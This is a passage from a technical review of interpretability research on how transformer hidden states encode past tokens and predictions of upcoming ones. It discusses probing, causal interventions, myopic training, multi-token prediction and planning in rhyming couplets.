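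Some descriptions were an exception. When He and colleagues added "a physicist" after "Einstein", and fitting descriptions after other names, the number of correct answers rose substantially, though most answers were still wrong. Incorrect descriptions didn't help, and the accurate but generic "a human" barely helped. So later tokens can carry a name forward under some conditions.

The words after the name evidently also help the model find and copy it, without storing it themselves. In a separate test, He and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name but let the answer position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the prompts, the answer position also attended much less to the name, and restoring that attention brought back nearly all the names in some form.

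These experiments show only what Qwen3-8B can retrieve when it answers. He and colleagues didn't train probes on the intervening words, so a decoder might still find traces of the name there that the model can't use.

Conversely, a probe can succeed on information that isn't needed for the model's prediction at that point. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Probes could also read how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task.

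Removing the directions that the depth probe used did not change accuracy in those versions. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by about one. The model therefore relied on reading the earlier bracket through attention, not on the nesting depth in the vector the experimenters edited. Depth may still matter elsewhere, because further interventions suggested that it helps determine where the head attends.

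The same method would work for earlier tokens in a language model. One would find the directions in one layer's hidden states that identify the preceding token, remove them, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, both at that position and at later ones. Removing the same number of random directions would provide a baseline. There is already evidence that GPT-2 small uses the preceding token, since changing which token its sharpest previous-token head copied also changed the model's prediction. No comparable test exists for the tokens that probes recover from Llama's hidden states, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that Llama relies on those tokens.

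## Telling memory of past tokens from prediction of upcoming ones

A causal model uses earlier tokens to predict later ones, so a hidden state usually carries information about both. Changing the training labels lets the same kind of linear probe decode either. Attention may have copied an earlier token into the hidden state, but a probe can only predict an upcoming token from information about the text so far.

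### The ceiling on prediction

In a causal model, the hidden state at position *t* is a fixed function of the text up to *t*. It therefore can't contain more information about an upcoming token than that text does:

$$I\big(h_t^{(\ell)};\, x_{t+k}\big) \;\le\; I\big(x_1, \dots, x_t;\; x_{t+k}\big) \quad \text{for } k \ge 1$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. Accuracy has a matching ceiling, the score of a perfect predictor with access to the whole text so far:

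$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_v P(x_{t+k} = v \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\Big]$$

For an earlier token, the text so far includes the answer, so the ceiling is 100%.

Suppose half of all texts begin "Rain fell on" and the other half "Snow fell on". After "Rain", the next token is "Paris" in 80% of cases and "Oslo" in 20%, and after "Snow" it is the other way round. Now probe the vector at "on":

| What the vector records | Accuracy, weather word (−2) | Accuracy, city (+1) | Bits about weather word | Bits about city |
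|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather word, always correctly | 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| The weather word, correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 74% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The best possible accuracy for the city is 80%, but the same accuracy for the weather word would mean getting a fifth of the answers wrong. The first vector contains no separate representation of the city, so the probe predicts the city entirely from a memory of the weather.

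The ceiling usually falls with distance, because more continuations become possible. Exceptions include the last word of a rhyming couplet, which can be easier to guess than the words just before it.

### What Future Lens measured

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well one hidden state predicts the next four tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open causal model with 28 layers and 4,096-dimensional vectors, on text from the Pile. They trained the linear methods on 100,000 positions and tested on 1,000 others, with more than 500 tokens of preceding text on average.

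The targets were the tokens GPT-J produces when it always outputs the most probable token. The preceding text determines that continuation, so the highest possible accuracy is 100% at every offset. A probe's errors therefore show how hard the continuation is to compute from one vector rather than how unpredictable language is.

Pal and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Linear probe.** This is the usual classifier over the whole vocabulary. With 50,400 entries, it has about 206 million weights.
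- **Linear map to a later hidden state.** A matrix of about 17 million weights estimates the final hidden state at a later position, and GPT-J's own output layer turns the estimate into a token. This gives the probe a ready-made vocabulary read-out, so it has less to learn, but the trained part is still linear.
- **Fixed prompt.** GPT-J processes an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something. At the prompt's last token, the experimenters replace the hidden state with the one they are studying, at the same layer. The remaining layers then act as a non-linear decoder that needs no training.
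- **Learned prompt.** Ten trained vectors take the place of the prompt's words, with a separate set for each layer. The training adjusts only these vectors, to make GPT-J's output match the original continuation. This can bring out information that an ordinary prompt would not.

The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer. Pal and colleagues call the next token *N* = 0, so their *N* = 1 is offset +2.

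| Method | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 48% is the learned prompt's accuracy at offset +2. A bigram table built from 900,000 Pile documents scored 20.1% at the same offset. The paper doesn't specify whether the table starts from the probed token or the one after it, which greatly affects how strong a baseline it is.

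Two features of the experiment inflate the 48% figure. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the test text is more predictable than average. The two prompt methods also receive the true tokens between the probed position and the target, one at offset +2 and three at +4. This probably explains why the fixed prompt improves with distance while the linear methods, which receive only the vector, get worse.

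Non-linear decoding therefore doesn't account for the entire gap between 29% and 48% at offset +2. To isolate the vector's contribution, one could keep the learned prompt and the intervening token but insert a hidden state from an unrelated text.

The best layer also depends on the offset. Accuracy for the next token peaks at the last layer, whereas the learned prompt's accuracy at offset +2 peaks at layer 14. After the transplant, the vector passes through the rest of the network, which can turn a remembered name into a prediction, so the earlier peak doesn't mean that GPT-J has already predicted the token by layer 14.

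### When a prediction is only memory

If a probe can predict upcoming tokens from a vector, that may show only that the vector holds the last few tokens. For example, a probe can name "time" two tokens ahead from a vector at "upon" that holds just "Once" and "upon", because "a time" nearly always follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many tokens ahead, although the task needs no planning.

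Pal and colleagues checked whether their results came mainly from completing long names. Accuracy for names was 44% at offset +2, slightly below the overall accuracy, so names are not the main source. But many other phrases also have common continuations.

A better test compares the probe with a predictor that receives only the last *n* tokens, including the one at the current position. Conditional probing can do this if its baseline receives all *n* tokens instead of just the current one. It then measures how many bits the hidden state adds to what those tokens provide. The baseline must account for combinations of tokens, since "Once" and "upon" together predict more than they do separately. One option is to run a language model on just those *n* tokens and give its predictions to both the baseline probe and the probe that receives the hidden state.

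A saving can mean that the vector holds information from further back in the text, or that the model has computed something the baseline couldn't. Raising *n* helps to separate the two. Once the baseline receives the whole text, the vector can't add any information (this follows from the data-processing inequality), so any remaining saving must come from computation.

#### "Marty McFly from"

Pal and colleagues illustrate their method with the text "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J receives as the five tokens "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". At every layer, they decode four upcoming tokens from the vector at "from". The read-out starts with "Oklahoma" at layer 5. It is "Australia movie" at layer 7, "movie Back to the" at layer 17, and "Back to the Future" at layer 25. At the last layer it is less coherent, reading "Back future".

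This example can't show that the vector contains more than a memory of the name, even though it looks like a prediction four tokens ahead. The five tokens are the entire text, so a predictor that receives all five has everything the vector could depend on. The example does show that the association with the film becomes easier to read in deeper layers.

The read-out at "Fly" also suggests that memory contributes. From layers 10 to 24, the predicted continuation there includes "Marty McFly", the name the model has just read.

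A useful test needs texts that end in the same five tokens but continue differently. Suppose one article discusses films and continues with "Back to the Future", while another discusses where fictional characters live and continues with "Hill Valley". The table shows invented probabilities for the correct token at offset +2.

| What the predictor receives | "to", film article | "Valley", article on homes |
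|---|---|---|
| "from" | 2% | 0.01% |
| All five tokens | 40% | 5% |
| All five tokens and the hidden state | 44% | 40% |
| Bits the hidden state adds to the five tokens | 0.14 | 3.0 |

The five-token predictor must give the same probabilities in both articles because it receives the same input. In the film article it does almost as well as the probe, so the probe's success there is little evidence that the vector contains anything beyond those five tokens. In the other article, the probe gives the right token eight times the probability that the predictor does. The hidden state must therefore contain information from earlier in that article, such as its topic.

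### Features for now and features for later

Even if a vector helps predict distant tokens, the model may not have computed anything specifically for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes features that don't help with the current prediction but will help at later positions. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

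Training allows for both. If we treat the weights used at each position *i* as a separate copy $\theta_i$, and write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j*, the training signal is

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with *j* = *i* reward the current prediction, and those with *j* > *i* reward position *i* for being useful to later positions that attend to it. Wu and colleagues removed the *j* > *i* terms and called the result myopic training. Later positions in a myopic model can still attend to earlier ones, but training never rewards the earlier ones for being useful to them.

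They first built a task that requires preparing for later tokens. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch. It must output *x* when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten preceding numbers when the switch is on. Computing each sine as its number arrives and adding them up later is much easier than computing all ten at once.

With the switch on 30% of the time, the normally trained model had a scaled loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes on the normal model showed that each position had computed its own sine after the first layer, before any position needed it.

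In the last layer of that model, the vector correlates with each of the ten earlier sines but stores only their sum, along a single direction. This complicates reading the past, because a probe for one earlier item can beat chance even though the vector doesn't store that item separately.

Ordinary language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on 64-token texts:

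| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Current token only, no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model still gets 94% of that benefit. At this size, most of what later positions use seems to be breadcrumbs. In tests on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt performance more as model size grew, so larger models may prepare more for later tokens. Those tests started from normally trained models, so they don't show what a large model would learn from myopic training alone.

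#### Keeping the preceding token for later

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, applied the same idea to a feature about the past. In one of their artificial tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that followed "A" most often in the first half. Knowing whether the preceding token is "A" does not help predict the random half, but the model needs to have recorded it by the time it reaches the second half.

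After normal training, probes could read this feature in the first half of the sequence. They read it much less well when training was myopic and the two halves used separate weights. Separate weights matter because, when weights are shared, a model that learns a feature for one position will also compute it at other positions, even where it is useless. A preceding token can therefore stay readable at a position that does not use it, either because later positions use it or because the weights are shared.

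On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a loss of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had found. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also defined "myopic" differently. Wu and colleagues let the loss at a later position train the matrices that prepare earlier vectors for attention, while Rofin and colleagues blocked this signal as well. Blocking it may account for part of the larger gap.

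Their test on Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, supports the breadcrumbs explanation. They trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens ahead and checked which of the model's features the maps relied on. To classify the features, they removed each one in turn and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later predictions. The maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions. So most of the information that makes upcoming tokens readable seems to be there because it helps predict the next token.

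### Training models to look further ahead

Many developers now train models to predict several upcoming tokens instead of just one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use some form of multi-token prediction. The extra predictions can improve the model. They can also speed up text generation, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them together.

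In the simplest design, each extra offset gets its own linear output layer. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025) notes that this amounts to linear probing of the hidden states. Unlike in ordinary probing, the model isn't frozen, so training can change its hidden states to make upcoming tokens easier to read. That seems to matter, since *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) found that the second token ahead was consistently easier to predict when the model trained along with the extra output layers than when it stayed frozen.

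Teoh trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, some to predict only the next token and others to predict the three after it as well. The models trained to predict further ahead had slightly higher perplexity, meaning they were more uncertain about the next token.

| Training | Perplexity, 167M parameters | Perplexity, 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 15.23 | 10.57 |
| Standard multi-token | 15.98 | 10.89 |
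| Soft-MTP | 15.95 | 10.74 |

Soft-MTP, Teoh's own method, trains the extra predictions to match the model's own later next-token predictions instead of the single token that happened to occur. This removes a very noisy part of the training signal. At 1.2 billion parameters, it eliminates about half of the increase in perplexity, so much of that increase comes from noisy training rather than a lack of capacity in the vector.

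Training a model to make the next token readable at earlier layers also makes later tokens more readable. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, compared Llama 3.2 1B with LayerSkip, a version further trained to predict the next token from its shallow layers as well. At every layer, they trained linear maps to predict the tokens one to three positions ahead (+1 to +3) in solutions to maths, coding and reasoning problems. At the middle layers, next-token accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher in LayerSkip. The advantage was smaller at +2 and +3, and disappeared at +3 on one coding benchmark.

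LayerSkip was not trained to predict tokens two or three places ahead, so its improvement at predicting them looks like another case of breadcrumbs. But there was no baseline that received only the last few tokens, and solutions to standard problems contain many predictable phrases.

The large speed-ups from multi-token drafting are not evidence of how much a single vector contains about upcoming tokens. One of Suleymanzade and colleagues' systems produced an average of nine tokens per drafting and checking step on maths problems, but its drafting positions can attend to the whole preceding text, so no single vector has to contain all nine.

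### Planning a word in advance

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Under this definition, being able to predict the later word from an earlier position is not enough to show planning.

One study tested Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer, "accountant", requires "an" instead of the more common "a". Of the models analysed in full, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and amplifying them made "an" more likely in cases it had got wrong.

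Here the token at offset +2 determines the token at +1, so representing the +2 token helps the model predict the next one. Ordinary next-token training therefore directly rewards this kind of planning.

Longer plans are harder to find. In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. This worked about 40% of the time for exact rhymes in the 14-billion-parameter model. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to produce than the original words did, so the models showed little sign of building the line around the rhyme. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which changing a planned rhyme word also changed the words before it.

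Couplets also show how easy it is to mistake memory for a plan. *Where's the Plan?* trained probes on the vector at the line break to predict the rhyming word that ends the second line, about eight tokens later. These probes did far better than probes for tokens eight places ahead in ordinary text. But if attention has copied "fright" from the end of the first line, a probe can learn to predict "night" from that memory alone.

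To test whether the models use this information, the experimenters replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. They did this at every layer in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time, and no other model did so more than 7% of the time. In nearly all the other models, replacing the vector at the rhyme word had a much larger effect. Those models evidently take the rhyme from the original word when it is needed, even where a probe can also find it at the line break.

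How far ahead a model computes may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated the mutual information between a compressed summary of a model's computation and the tokens the model then produced. The summary was informative mainly about the next few tokens on text from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively informative about later tokens on path-finding problems.

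### Do past and future compete for space?

In Llama-2-7b, information about earlier tokens fades with depth while information about the next token grows. Voita and colleagues saw the same shift in a much smaller causal model. Predictions may displace the information about earlier tokens, or the two trends may have separate causes, with later layers writing predictions and the model no longer refreshing or using the older information.

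Lack of room is an unlikely cause in wide models, since an idealized estimate is that a 4,096-dimensional vector can hold about 200 tokens. Predictions could still compete with earlier tokens in a weaker way, because they add to the vector's length and so reduce the share that earlier tokens make up.

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments bears on this indirectly. They trained a copy of their GPT-2 model that received its earlier hidden states from a separate frozen model, so its own vectors only had to serve the current prediction. The loss fell only from 3.28 to 3.26. It should have fallen much further if storing information for later positions had been taking up space needed for the current prediction. This suggests that the two tasks conflict little, at least in a small model with short texts, though the experiment doesn't measure memory of particular tokens.

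Feucht and colleagues could still identify the token before a one-token name in nearly every case, even though the model also has to predict the next token at the name's position. This is further evidence against simple displacement, because if prediction alone pushed out earlier tokens, this one should fade too.

Several experiments could test the two explanations more directly:

| Change | If past and future compete | If the trends merely coincide |
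|---|---|---|
| Widen the vectors but keep the same depth and training text | Earlier tokens fade less | Earlier tokens fade about as much |
| Train the model to predict more upcoming tokens | Earlier tokens fade more | Little change |
| Also train the last layer to name the preceding token | Next-token prediction gets clearly worse | Next-token prediction barely changes |
| Remove what remains of the preceding token in a late layer | Next-token prediction improves | No improvement |

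The second experiment needs care because a model that predicts further ahead may have more use for earlier tokens and so keep them readable. The third is the cleanest because it requires the model to remember more without changing what it has to predict. The noise from a second training objective could still raise the loss, as it did in Teoh's models, so the comparison should include an equally difficult extra task that doesn't involve earlier tokens.

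It would take less compute to start by training probes for offsets −1 to −3 on Llama 3.2 1B and its LayerSkip version. The readability of the next token differs by up to 22 points between the two models' middle layers. If memory of past tokens competes with prediction of upcoming ones, earlier tokens should be harder to read in LayerSkip at those layers, after subtracting what can be predicted from the position's own token alone.
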